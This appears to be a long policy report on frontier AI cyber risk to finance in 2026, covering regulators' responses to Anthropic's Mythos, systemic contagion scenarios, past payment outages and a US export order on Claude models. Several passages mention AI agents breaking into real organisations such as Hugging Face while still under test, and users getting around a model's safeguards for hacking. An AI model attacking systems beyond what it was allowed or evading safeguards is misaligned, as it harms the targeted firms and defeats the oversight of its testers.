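The Bank of Canada met the country's main banks and financial firms the same week, on Friday 10 April, to discuss the model. Two days later Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, told CBS News that the world couldn't protect the international monetary system "against massive cyber risks". AFP's *Global monetary system not ready for AI cyber threats* reports that she wanted more attention to guardrails.

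The IMF and World Bank spring meetings opened in Washington the next day. Most policymakers had expected to discuss the Middle East, private credit and government debt, but they talked about Mythos instead, according to *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*, a Financial Times story carried by The Irish Times. Officials at the meetings were most worried that the model could link several flaws into one attack by itself, on a scale that people couldn't match.

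Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, who also chairs the Financial Stability Board, said at Columbia University on 14 April that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open". Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026) adds that he asked central banks and regulators to work out the model's implications quickly.

Others at the meetings had similar fears and made equally general requests. Tobias Adrian of the IMF told governments to be "extremely proactive" about cybersecurity policy, according to Bloomberg's *IMF Urges Nations to Stay at Frontier of Mounting AI Risks* (2026). Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, called Anthropic a responsible company but worried about the model falling into the wrong hands. She said everyone wanted a framework for governing such models but that none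 existed.

Bailey wasn't sure when regulators should act. He said they may miss the target or distort the technology if they act too early, but "things can get out of control" if they act too late.

### Banks with the model and banks without it

JPMorgan Chase had access to the model from the start, as a launch partner in Project Glasswing. Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and BNY had access by their April earnings calls. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, said the model "shows a lot of vulnerabilities that need to be fixed". Gonzalo Luchetti, Citigroup's finance chief, promised the "degree of urgency that it requires". Ted Pick, Morgan Stanley's chief executive, was more optimistic. "AI is our friend," he said, and the bank was looking for places in its infrastructure that the model could improve.

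S&P Global (2026) reported that eurozone banks still had no access on 8 May, a month after the Treasury meeting. One senior banker in Europe told the Financial Times that the matter was obviously serious if Anthropic's claims were true, but that it was too early to know.

Some European regulators also said they lacked information. François-Louis Michaud, the new head of the European Banking Authority, said the authority was still contemplating "the right answer", but it had already been hiring security specialists to supervise the banks' main IT suppliers. A spokesperson for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, told S&P Global that existing ways of disclosing flaws and distributing patches could become "structurally inadequate".

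Banks without the model could still benefit when suppliers used it to fix shared software. The Dutch bank ING worked with suppliers that belonged to Project Glasswing, and Sergio Ermotti, the chief executive of UBS, said his bank was doing much the same. If Microsoft uses Mythos Preview to fix a flaw in Windows, a bank in Amsterdam can install the patch as soon as JPMorgan can. But a bank without the model couldn't use it to search its own programs, and its supervisor couldn't check Anthropic's claims.

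At Bailey's request, Anthropic agreed to brief the finance ministries and central banks in the Financial Stability Board on the weaknesses the model had found, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic to brief global financial regulators on cyber flaws*. The White House had recently asked Anthropic not to distribute the model more widely, so a briefing was probably the most that many countries could get.

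### Why this model caused alarm

Officials were far more alarmed in April than they had been by earlier cases of AI hacking. Anthropic had disclosed the Chinese espionage campaign in November 2025, and the Mexican breach became public a few months later.

Those attacks had particular victims, some of them badly defended, so a bank with good security could assume it was safer. Mythos Preview, by contrast, had found serious flaws in every major operating system and browser. Every bank, however well run, uses this software and has to wait for somebody else to fix it.

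Anthropic's decision to withhold the model also made its claims more believable, because a company that doesn't sell its best product gives up revenue. Sceptics pointed out that the decision was excellent publicity. Officials didn't need to settle that argument before acting, because a meeting takes little time and even those who thought the claims were probably exaggerated had good reason to hold one.

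Lack of access to the model is a weaker explanation for the alarm. Some US authorities reportedly had the model, and the UK AI Security Institute had tested it in April. If ignorance had been the main cause, American and British officials should have been the calmest, but they were among the most vocal. Lack of access does explain why European regulators had so little definite to say, and why Japan, Australia and Britain all sought briefings, as The Next Web's *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos* reports.

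The timing probably also helped the news spread faster among the world's finance ministers and central bankers. Anthropic made its announcement less than a week before they met in Washington, where Bessent had just summoned the banks.

### The case that little had changed

Several bankers thought the officials were treating an old problem as a new one. Robin Vince, BNY's chief executive, called the model an "entirely predictable evolution of the technology". Jeremy Barnum, JPMorgan's finance chief, accepted that it seemed much more capable, but said this was still "happening on a continuum" that his bank had long been dealing with. Jacobo Diaz Garcia, the finance chief of Spain's Bankinter, expected defenders as well as attackers to use the new tool.

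Schneier and some other security specialists also thought Anthropic was overselling the model.

Barnum was right about the continuum. The UK institute's scores had been climbing since 2023, and anyone who followed them would have expected a model like this sooner or later. But steady growth can still overwhelm a bank. Suppose a bank can deal with 100 newly found flaws a month, and the number it has to handle starts at 60 and grows by half every year. After one year it has 90 a month and copes. After another year at the same growth rate it has 135, and its backlog of unfixed flaws grows by 35 every month.

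By the summer, officials had accepted part of the bankers' case. In the IMF note *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) worry less about new kinds of attack than about the speed and breadth of familiar ones. The remaining disagreement was about how much speed matters. Bailey wrote in July that firms should not treat frontier AI as "a minor extension of the existing cyber threat".

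Vince and Barnum spoke on earnings calls, where bank executives have good reason to keep shareholders calm. Officials have the opposite incentive, since people blame them much more for a crisis they missed than for a warning that came to nothing. These incentives don't fully explain the difference in tone, because Ermotti was also on an earnings call when he said that cyber risk was now as important as credit and market risk.

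### The G7 and the Five Eyes

*Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026), by IMF staff, warned on 7 May that attacks on several firms at once through their shared software could cause a "macro-financial shock", with interrupted payments, a loss of confidence and forced sales of assets.

They also said the risk was limited for the time being because few people had access to the most capable models, and because specialised financial software is closed-source, which makes it harder to attack than open-source code. They expected both protections to erode quickly.

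The finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in Paris later that month but agreed on little about frontier AI. Their communiqué of 19 May gave it one sentence, in a paragraph that also covered quantum computing (G7, 2026). A group of experts would map the risks and opportunities and, "where appropriate", share more information and identify best practices. The paragraph did not provide for shared access to the models or common rules for releasing them.

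It didn't name Mythos either. According to Mondo Visione's *Discussions On The Second Day Of The G7 Finance Ministers* (2026), Japan's finance minister, Katayama, named it at a press conference that day but otherwise described the same agreement.

A blunter warning came on 22 June from the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which form the Five Eyes intelligence partnership. They said frontier models would transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026).

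They addressed business leaders in general, and asked them to:

- expose fewer systems to the outside
- patch faster
- deal with software that nobody supports any more
- control more tightly who can log in to critical systems
- rehearse for a break-in

The agencies admitted that none of this was new but said it had become more urgent. They cited no tests or incidents, so readers had to take the forecast on trust. It has held up fairly well. Within about three months, OpenAI had rated one of its models "Critical" for hacking ability, and the break-ins at South Korean banks had become public.

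Finance officials also spoke more bluntly in June. Georgieva said models like Mythos "can be used to destroy the financial system", a much stronger claim than IMF staff had made in May. In *Agents of change*, a more measured speech, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) urged central banks to adapt fast and cooperate so that the next technological surprise wouldn't become a test of financial stability.

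### What Bailey asked for, from July to November

Bailey made his most careful public assessment on 9 July in his *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* (2026), addressed to her as chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee. Its evidence of danger consists of tests, including the British institute's evaluation of GPT-5.5. These tests had shown that models could plan and carry out attacks by themselves.

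He also said the tests didn't show that a model could reliably attack a well-defended target in the real world. Other evidence suggested that the best models still struggled to work reliably and covertly for long periods, and they were expensive to run at scale. So far, people seemed to have used them mainly to find and fix flaws.

Bailey warned that these limits might not last, and one of them soon looked doubtful. Two days after the letter's date, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a real target, though it may not count as well defended in Bailey's sense.

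According to the letter, the balance between attackers and defenders would depend on how quickly firms improved at fixing flaws, whether new abilities were more useful for attack or defence, and how soon criminals got the models. Banks and their supervisors can work on the first of these but can do little about the other two, which may be why Bailey increasingly directed his requests to governments and AI companies over the following months.

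Two weeks later Bailey defended the Bank against a Daily Mail writer who had called its cyber defences unsophisticated. In his *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail* (2026) he called this "totally wrong, unfounded and dangerous", though he wouldn't describe the defences, presumably for security reasons. He also repeated the Bank's call for countries to coordinate the testing of frontier models before wider deployment. In April he had wondered when the right time for rules would be, but by July he evidently thought that at least some testing couldn't wait.

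Bailey's letter of 28 August took this request to a much larger group, the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* (Muncaster, 2026) lists the July incidents as background to the warning. Bailey wrote that frontier AI might change the "speed, scale and economics" of cyber risk. An attack could then undermine confidence across markets, especially because so many firms depend on a few suppliers.

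The FSB (2026) summarised the letter on 31 August and called the effect on cyber risk "the most immediate concern", which in context refers to concerns about frontier AI. Bailey didn't rank hacking above every other danger to markets, and the letter also dealt with government debt, private credit and investors who borrow to buy expensive shares.

He asked the G20 governments to support the safe release of new models "as a priority". He asked financial firms to make sure they could restore critical systems from "bare metal", which means rebuilding them on empty machines because nothing on the old ones can be trusted.

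The first request went to finance ministers and central bankers, who don't usually decide when an AI company may release a model, and the FSB promised only to consider what it could do within its own mandate. But the G20 had one advantage over the G7 and the Five Eyes because it includes China, whose companies make some of the best open-weight models, and India, whose cyber agencies later warned about thefts from financial firms there.

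In late August, more than 100 banks, technology firms and other companies published a letter warning of many more AI-driven attacks in the coming months, SiliconANGLE reported. They urged organisations to give their technical staff AI security tools. The advice is reasonable, though some of the technology firms that signed presumably sell such tools.

On 30 September, the day the South Korean breaches became public, Bailey again called on governments to do more testing before companies release their models (Lyon, 2026, *Bailey calls for greater AI testing as risks to economy rise*). *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) reports that he also wanted a "kill switch", a way of shutting an AI system down in an emergency. Such a switch could stop a model that runs on its maker's computers, but it's hard to see how it would stop an open-weight model that a criminal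 has already downloaded.

SIAF's *Central Bank Independence in Today's World* (2026) had announced Bailey's lecture at the University of Zurich on 9 November as a talk on the position of central banks. In it, he said AI investment was helping to support economic activity in Britain, and warned that investors might be paying for gains that would arrive late or never. According to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey Sees AI Aiding UK Activity* (2026), he also said that frontier AI had increased the risk of cyberattacks. In August he had written only that it "may" change that risk. If EconoTimes' paraphrase is accurate, he had become more certain, and the attacks on banks that autumn would justify that change.

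### April's fears and November's evidence

Officials had relied on Anthropic's claims about the flaws. Those claims proved mostly accurate, although many of the flaws were less serious than the model had rated them.

The officials were also right that the ability would spread. By July, public models had caught up on the British institute's simulated company network, so the first of the IMF staff's two protections lasted about three months.

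The second, the closed nature of financial software, mattered less than the staff had hoped. Some of the thieves in India didn't need to find a flaw in the payment software, because they could misuse the normal payment process.

The April warnings focused too heavily on one model. The attacker in South Korea, for example, relied mainly on a model from DeepSeek.

Georgieva's fear for the monetary system has not come true, and the losses reported so far from South Korea and India are tiny relative to the financial system. But seven months without a rare disaster is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of one were 10% a year, seven months would pass without it about 94% of the time.

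The April statements also focused on what would happen if criminals or hostile states obtained the models. In July, agents attacked real organisations while OpenAI and the British institute were still testing the models. Restricting access to trusted users doesn't protect anyone from such attacks. The two incidents also complicate Bailey's main request, because more testing before release will improve safety only if the testers can contain the agents.

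## How an attack could spread through markets: the European Systemic Risk Board's scenarios

In the autumn of 2026, attackers took data and money from particular banks in South Korea and India, but the rest of the financial system carried on. Officials worry more about an attack that also harms firms that weren't attacked. The ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (July 2026) ends with three hypothetical scenarios for the European Union. The ESRB gives them no probabilities and says they don't cover every possibility. The same month, it also issued a formal warning after rating systemic cyber risk "severe", according to Tronco's *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat* (2026).

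### Theft, espionage and sabotage

In the mildest scenario, criminals get hold of frontier models and attack small and medium-sized banks, crypto firms and other financial companies. They pick targets with weak security and money that is easy to move. Most of the banks lose little, although one fails and the authorities have to step in. Several crypto firms suffer catastrophic damage, and some go bankrupt. Customers of smaller banks then move their deposits to larger ones. Rating agencies downgrade the smaller banks, which makes borrowing more expensive for them and drives more money away.

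In the espionage scenario, only a few powerful states have the best models. Their intelligence services use the models to spy on Europe's large banks, central banks and supervisors, and within three months they have hidden access to most of them. The banks notice oddities but generally attribute them to noise in their systems. Payments work normally throughout. Foreign competitors receive the stolen information and use it to gradually take market share from European banks.

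The most severe scenario begins when a hostile state obtains a fully working AI model. The state breaks into Europe's payment, clearing and settlement systems and prepares a disinformation campaign, while intelligence analysts expect it to attack the defence industry, energy and water. When the state can no longer hide that it has the model, it attacks earlier than planned, launches the campaign, and leaks the model so that criminals and activists can join in. The backup arrangements can't cope with so many failures at once, and the financial sector suffers severe short-term and long-term damage.

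The theft scenario comes closest to what happened that autumn. The one difference is that the South Korean attacker got into some of the country's largest banks, so a worried depositor would have had no obvious place to move money. Outsiders can't check whether the espionage scenario is already happening, because everything would still seem to work.

The sabotage scenario matters most for markets, but the ESRB simply assumes the hardest step, that the backup arrangements fail. It also doesn't estimate how long payments would stop or how much banks would lose.

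### Why scale matters more than new kinds of attack

All of the scenarios could happen with existing kinds of attack. Adrian and colleagues argue in their IMF note that AI adds to the danger mainly through scale. With AI, attackers can find weaknesses in widely used software faster and more often, and exploit them at many firms at about the same time.

Attacking many banks at the same time matters because victims can warn others. Suppose a skilled team needs two weeks to break into each bank through the same flaw. If the first bank notices within days and tells the rest, most of them can patch the flaw before the team reaches them. A gang that runs twenty AI agents at once could attack twenty banks on the same night, and a warning from one would come too late for the others.

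Adrian and colleagues cite figures from the security company CrowdStrike. In 2025, intruders took an average of 29 minutes to start moving from the first machine they broke into to others, 65% less than a year earlier. Activity by attackers who use AI rose by 89%. The second figure is harder to interpret because some of the increase may come from existing attackers who have started using AI.

### An example with twenty banks

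This example is invented. Twenty banks each have a 2% chance of a serious outage in any given month.

If the outages are independent, the chance that exactly k banks fail is C(20, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98²⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k banks from twenty. Summing this over k from 10 to 20 gives a chance of about 1.6 in a trillion that ten or more fail in the same month, which is equivalent to once in roughly 50 billion years.

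Now suppose that all twenty banks depend on one component, which has a 2% chance of failing each month and is the only thing that can stop them. The chance that ten or more fail together in a given month is now 2%, so this would happen about once every four years on average. Each bank is as reliable as before, so a supervisor who examined the banks' outage records one at a time would see no difference.

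Real banks are somewhere in between, but even a little shared risk makes simultaneous outages far more likely. If the shared component causes only a tenth of each bank's outages, it fails in 0.2% of months. The chance of ten or more banks failing together in a given month is then about 0.2%, still more than a billion times higher than if the outages were independent.

Using a greater variety of software has limited benefit because it makes a failure of every bank less likely but a smaller group failure more likely. Suppose twenty banks all use the same component, which has a 2% chance of failing in a given month. If ten of them switch to another component that has the same chance of failing independently, the chance that all twenty banks fail in the same month drops from 2% to 0.04%, but the chance that at least ten fail nearly doubles, to about 4%.

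### How trouble moves from one firm to another

If attackers found a flaw in a program that half of Europe's banks use for remote access, they could write one exploit, adapt it to each bank, and break into every bank that hadn't patched in time. The ESRB points out that how far such an attack spreads depends on the program's market share. Each bank would at first see only its own emergency, and by the time the banks realised they had the same problem, they would all be asking the same supplier for help.

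An attacker can also target a company that serves banks instead of the banks themselves. Tronco reports that a ransomware attack on the payment processor BridgePay in February 2026 left some American shops and local governments able to take only cash. A bank may not know it depends on such a company, because its suppliers have their own suppliers. EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026) reports the European Central Bank's view that dependence on outside providers is a risk even for banks with strong security.

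Blocked payments can leave a bank short of cash even if it owns far more than it owes. Suppose such a bank starts the day with €30 million in its central bank account, expects €100 million from other banks by noon and has to pay out €110 million by four o'clock. Normally it would end the day with €20 million. If the incoming money doesn't arrive, the bank is €80 million short.

The bank can borrow the money or delay its own payments, which passes the shortage on to others. It can also sell bonds. If many banks sell at once, bond prices fall, and firms that had no trouble with payments lose money too. *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (Adrian, 2026) lists synchronised trading strategies among the risks of AI. Trading programs that all sell at the same moment would make the fall steeper.

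The effect also depends on which part of the system breaks. If the whole settlement system stops, banks can neither receive money nor send it, so many of the shortages cancel out. A failure at one large bank can be worse if that bank can still receive payments but can't send any. Money then builds up in its account, and the other banks run increasingly short of cash.

Corrupted data is more dangerous than an outage, because a bank that doubts its records can't safely pay anyone. Suppose an intruder alters account balances for three weeks before anybody notices. Every backup from those weeks would contain false balances. The bank would have to restore an older copy and then check or repeat every payment made since, which is about 42 million payments if it handles two million a day.

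Customers who can't reach their money, or who hear that others can't, may try to withdraw it. Anyone with rent due tomorrow has a good reason to leave a bank that may be offline, although the ESRB describes moving money to a seemingly safer place as an irrational response. Banks lend out most of their deposits for long periods, so even a sound bank runs out of cash if enough customers leave. False rumours can cause the same problem at a bank that nobody has attacked, which is why the sabotage scenario includes a disinformation campaign.

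Finance also shares cloud services, software and networks with energy, telecoms and the rest of the economy, so Adrian and colleagues expect trouble to spread in both directions. A power cut or a failed phone network stops card terminals and cash machines, and data centres can run on generators only until their fuel runs out. Trouble would probably spread more slowly from banks to power companies. A power company that can't collect bills or pay for fuel will eventually struggle to supply electricity, but its suppliers may wait a few days for their money.

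Few countries have a good substitute for online payments. Tronco reports that 92% of the 25 central banks surveyed in December said offline payments were unavailable or existed only in limited or proprietary forms. More than 70% thought a one-day outage at their country's biggest payment provider would seriously threaten financial stability. One of the survey's publishers, Giesecke+Devrient, sells payment technology, but the answers came from the central banks.

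### Three outages without an attacker

Important financial systems have failed several times in recent years without causing a crisis. None of these three outages was an attack.

| Outage | Cause | Length | What limited the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England settlement system, August 2023 | Corrupted database | About 6 hours | An older backup and separate arrangements for urgent settlements |
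| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Faulty update to security software | Varied by firm | Exchanges kept running, and prepared firms restored key services first |
| TARGET, the euro area's settlement services, February 2025 | A storage component and its backup failed together | 8 to 10 hours | A second site and a much later end to the working day |

The Bank of England's *Real-Time Gross Settlement (RTGS) system and CHAPS Annual Report 2022/23* (2023) describes an outage on 14 August 2023 in the system that settles Britain's largest payments. A rare bug in a supplier's software had corrupted a database at both of the Bank's sites. Staff found the cause before the system was due to open at 6 a.m., but their first attempt to restore the database failed because the backup was corrupted too. An earlier backup worked, and settlement resumed at 12.20 p.m. The Bank stayed open an hour late to finish the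 day's £336 billion of payments.

Urgent foreign-exchange payments went through a separate arrangement that morning, and the system for settling share and bond trades used cash it already held. The Bank also had a third settlement system ready, built on different technology, but didn't need it. SWIFT supplies that system and carries ordinary payment messages, so a serious failure at SWIFT might affect both the third system and ordinary payments. The Bank launched a new main system in April 2025, according to the National Audit Office's *The Bank of England's Real-Time Gross Settlement system renewal programme* (2025).

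The TARGET outage of 27 February 2025 did more harm. It stopped both T2, which settles large payments between banks, and T2S, which settles trades in shares and bonds. The ECB's *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025* says T2 was down for about ten hours and T2S for about eight, but it has probably swapped the two figures. *On the treatment of settlement fails*, a statement from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, says the trouble began at 8.07 a.m. in T2S and at 10.15 a.m. in T2, and settlement resumed around 6 p.m.

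A wrong diagnosis made the outage longer. Reuters' *How Europe dodged a payment disaster in 10 hours of tech meltdown* (2025) explains that technicians first blamed the database. If they had been right, switching to the backup site would have copied the error there, so they spent hours searching the transactions for a mistake. They didn't find the broken hardware until the afternoon.

Meanwhile, banks had to enter urgent payments by hand through an emergency channel, which handled only a few dozen. The two systems normally process hundreds of thousands a day. More than 15,000 people in Greece received their welfare payments late, and many in Austria waited for salaries and pensions. The operators also moved the main deadline for settling trades from 4 p.m. to 10 p.m., according to The TRADE's *European trade settlement outage resolved after incident reverberates through market on Thursday*.

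The next day was the end of the month, when millions of people expected to be paid. Alistair Milne, a finance professor, told Reuters that if the outage had continued, banks would have had to decide whether to credit customers' accounts and trust that the money would eventually arrive.

The CrowdStrike failure hit far more organisations but left the central systems mostly unaffected. Finextra's *Global IT outage a wake up call for financial markets* reports that exchanges' order books kept working, while brokers' trading software had problems. TechRadar's *UK finance regulator wants businesses to better prepare for IT meltdowns* (2024) reports an estimated $1.15 billion in losses for the banking sector.

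Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found "minimal consumer harm" from the CrowdStrike outage. The FCA's *CrowdStrike outage* says that firms did better if they already knew which services mattered most and what each one needed to run. But some affected firms supported important services at other firms, which widened the disruption. People in Britain withdrew more cash than usual on the morning of the outage, according to FStech's *FCA tells financial firms to increase operational resilience after CrowdStrike chaos*. This was a very mild version of the withdrawals officials fear, and people may have withdrawn cash just because they expected their cards not to work.

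In all three cases, nobody was trying to keep the systems down. An attacker could have struck TARGET on payday, damaged the Bank of England's older backups, or left false clues to prolong the search for the cause. An intruder who still had access could also have undone repairs.

Defenders can also stop a settlement system themselves by rushing software updates. The ECB's T2 payment system failed briefly on 29 June 2026 and again for about 40 minutes on 6 July. The same software update caused both failures, according to The Paypers' *ECB payment system hit by second outage in a week* (2026). The ECB hasn't blamed urgent patching, but the ESRB expects more such outages if banks and settlement systems have to install updates faster.

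### What investors seemed to expect

Share prices around the announcement of Mythos Preview are another kind of evidence. Aldasoro and colleagues studied publicly traded security companies. They first used prices from 2 December 2025 to 20 March 2026, before news of the model leaked, to measure how each share normally moved with the Nasdaq 100, an index of large American companies, many of them in technology.

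They then subtracted the return this relationship predicted from each day's actual return, to remove the effect of movements in the whole market, and added up the differences starting from the day before the announcement. For example, if a share normally rises 1.2% when the index rises 1%, but falls 3% on such a day, its abnormal return is minus 4.2%.

Security shares fell sharply on this measure after 7 April, even though more dangerous attackers should make companies buy more protection. Many observers thought investors expected AI to make existing security products obsolete. Aldasoro and colleagues also mention a more hopeful explanation, that companies would need less protection because the new models would help them defend themselves.

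Share prices can't show which explanation is right, because security companies would sell less under either one. The study covers only a few days, and one of its groups contains just two companies, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto, so other news about either could have affected the result. Alarming news about hacking doesn't always push security shares down. They soared in December, when the US government revealed secret weaknesses in encryption.

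Neither explanation implies that investors expected a financial crisis. Bank share prices, or the cost of insuring banks' debts against default, would have been a better test of whether they did.

### What the usual remedies can stop

As of early December 2026, nobody had reported an AI-enabled attack that caused a systemic crisis, but the number of smaller attacks had grown. Son Dakika's *Dünyanın dört bir yanında banka hesaplarına siber saldırı! Milyonlarca dolar çalındı* (2026), a Turkish news report from November, said that 37 South Korean institutions had been affected. It also described unauthorised withdrawals from hundreds of customers' accounts in Taiwan and an alleged attack in France involving about $133 million. It isn't clear whether AI played any part in the Taiwanese and French cases.

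Direct losses are unlikely to cause a crisis by themselves. According to Tronco, the IMF estimated in 2024 that extreme losses from a cyber incident had more than quadrupled since 2017, to $2.5 billion. A very large bank could absorb that. But Britain's main settlement system handles over £775 billion on an average day, so a long stoppage could do much more damage than a theft.

Central bank lending is the strongest remedy for cash shortages and withdrawals. A bank hands over bonds as security, and the central bank adds money to the bank's account. In the earlier example, the bank that was €80 million short could borrow that amount in the morning and repay it when its own money arrived. Nobody would have to sell bonds in a hurry, and depositors who saw that the bank could pay would have less reason to withdraw their money.

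But this lending relies on some of the same systems an attacker might hit. According to the ECB, banks had trouble handing over bonds as security during the TARGET outage because T2 and T2S were both down. A central bank can create unlimited amounts of its own currency, but that doesn't help a bank that can't receive the money or pass it on.

Backups work well against broken hardware, and against ransomware if the attacker can't reach them. They are less useful when many firms have the same flaw, because a restored computer still has that flaw until somebody patches it. To recover from corrupted data, a bank needs a copy made before the intruder arrived and a way to work out which later payments were genuine.

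Manual procedures can protect the few payments that would do the most damage if they were late, but they can't replace a settlement system. Twenty clerks working around the clock, each entering one payment every two minutes, would need more than 16 days to enter 240,000 payments.

None of these measures repairs a cloud provider, a power station or a phone network. A bank needs a second supplier ready to take over, or enough generators and fuel to keep running until service returns. It can also use segmentation to limit how far an intruder gets, which Adrian and colleagues call reducing the "blast radius".

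That protection can conflict with the use of AI for defence. After the attacks on South Korea's banks, the authorities considered relaxing the rules on separating banks' networks so that the banks could use more AI tools, according to *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026). Such tools might help banks detect intruders sooner, but they might also give intruders more ways into the networks.

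Andrew Bailey's August letter to the G20 asked firms and their technology suppliers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms" (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). This is sensible, because help that is available to one bank may not be available to twenty at once. If four specialist teams each need three days to rebuild one bank's systems, the last of twenty banks gets its systems back after 15 days.

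How long a disruption lasts may matter even more than how many firms it hits. The Bank of England aims to settle all critical payments by the end of the day, because debts left unpaid overnight cause more problems. All three outages above were short enough for staff to extend the working day or restore the main services before serious shortages built up. Corrupting data seems the most likely way for an attacker to defeat these remedies, since a bank may need days to work out which records it can trust, and lending it money won't speed that up.

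## The US export order of June 2026 and government control over models

Even banks that prepare for attacks can't control who gets the AI models that make attacks easier. In June 2026 the US government used export law to restrict two of the most capable models. It withdrew the order after 18 days, but by then companies and governments abroad had seen how quickly the US could cut off their access.

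### Two models switched off

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model. The company sold Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, to the general public. Only a small number of Project Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for defensive work.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's foreign employees. The government feared that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use the model for hacking. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

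On 26 June the department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners, but only for Mythos 5. This let some US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure use the model again. The government lifted the whole order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Glasswing's foreign partners waited longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government.

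Another AI developer limited the initial release of its next models at the government's request, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It launched them on 26 June, first to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials.

### The legal basis

US export law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods, software or know-how abroad. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, so the order could cover Anthropic's foreign staff.

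The department used an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule would need. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says the department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule about exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

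The military intelligence rule doesn't fit the order well, because the rule applies to particular countries, while the order applied to foreigners from any country. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog adds that the letter didn't explain how a foreign intelligence service would use the models.

It is also doubtful whether using a model over the internet is an export. When someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the model's parameters stay on the server and only the answer crosses the border. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department published opinions that remote use of software generally isn't an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote use, which suggests its members thought the existing law didn't cover it.

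Rozenshtein, a law professor, still finds the government's authority plausible. Export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, which might include a working exploit written by a model. But this argument supports blocking only dangerous answers. To justify a complete ban, the government would have to show that Fable 5's safeguards couldn't reliably distinguish dangerous answers from harmless ones.

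An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. Since the government has withdrawn the order, the courts may never rule on it, and nothing prevents the government from trying again. As a more predictable alternative, Mayer Brown suggests that the department publish the technical thresholds that make a model subject to control.

### What ended the order

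Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported problem in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, government testers at CAISI tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

The company also promised to give officials earlier access to major new models, report serious safeguard failures quickly, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the end of the restrictions to such promises, according to the German broadcaster DW. Lutnick said in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department had evaluated the models' current "diversion risks", meaning the risk that they would reach the wrong users.

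None of this gave the next company a published standard to meet. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun drafting one for judging how serious it is when someone gets around a model's safeguards. It would score four things:

- how much the method adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to use
- how easily an attacker could learn of it

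By Anthropic's account, the June finding would have scored low on the first of these, because weaker public models could do the same things. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the research report behind the order, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with it (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)). David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, defended the order as a last resort. He said Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

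EFF, a digital-rights group, sees the order as part of a campaign against Anthropic, which was already in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. But the government lifted the order within three weeks, once Anthropic had a technical fix, which is easier to explain if officials were genuinely worried about security.

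The public evidence suggests that they overreacted, but it comes largely from Anthropic, which gave Moussouris the report. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* also warned at the time that almost everything known about the order was second-hand.

### What Europe lost

European financial institutions had to wait longer than American ones for models of this kind. At first, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offered them access. The companies later gave access to some EU institutions, but not in every member state, according to the ESRB. The June order then cut off access to Anthropic's latest models, which institutions could use to find flaws before attackers did.

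The ESRB wrote in July that the order had effectively halted Project Glasswing. That may overstate the effect, since Anthropic said its other models weren't affected, and partners may have kept the older Mythos Preview. The ESRB's larger worry was that a foreign government could use access as a "coercion tool". In a trade dispute, for example, Washington could threaten to cut off the models that European banks use to check their software. Losing those models would leave the banks more exposed to attack, so the threat alone might win concessions.

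Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that nobody should read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally. He is probably right about the motive, because the order also shut out American customers and Anthropic's own researchers. But the ESRB's argument doesn't depend on the motive, because a bank is equally exposed whether it loses its tools by accident or through coercion.

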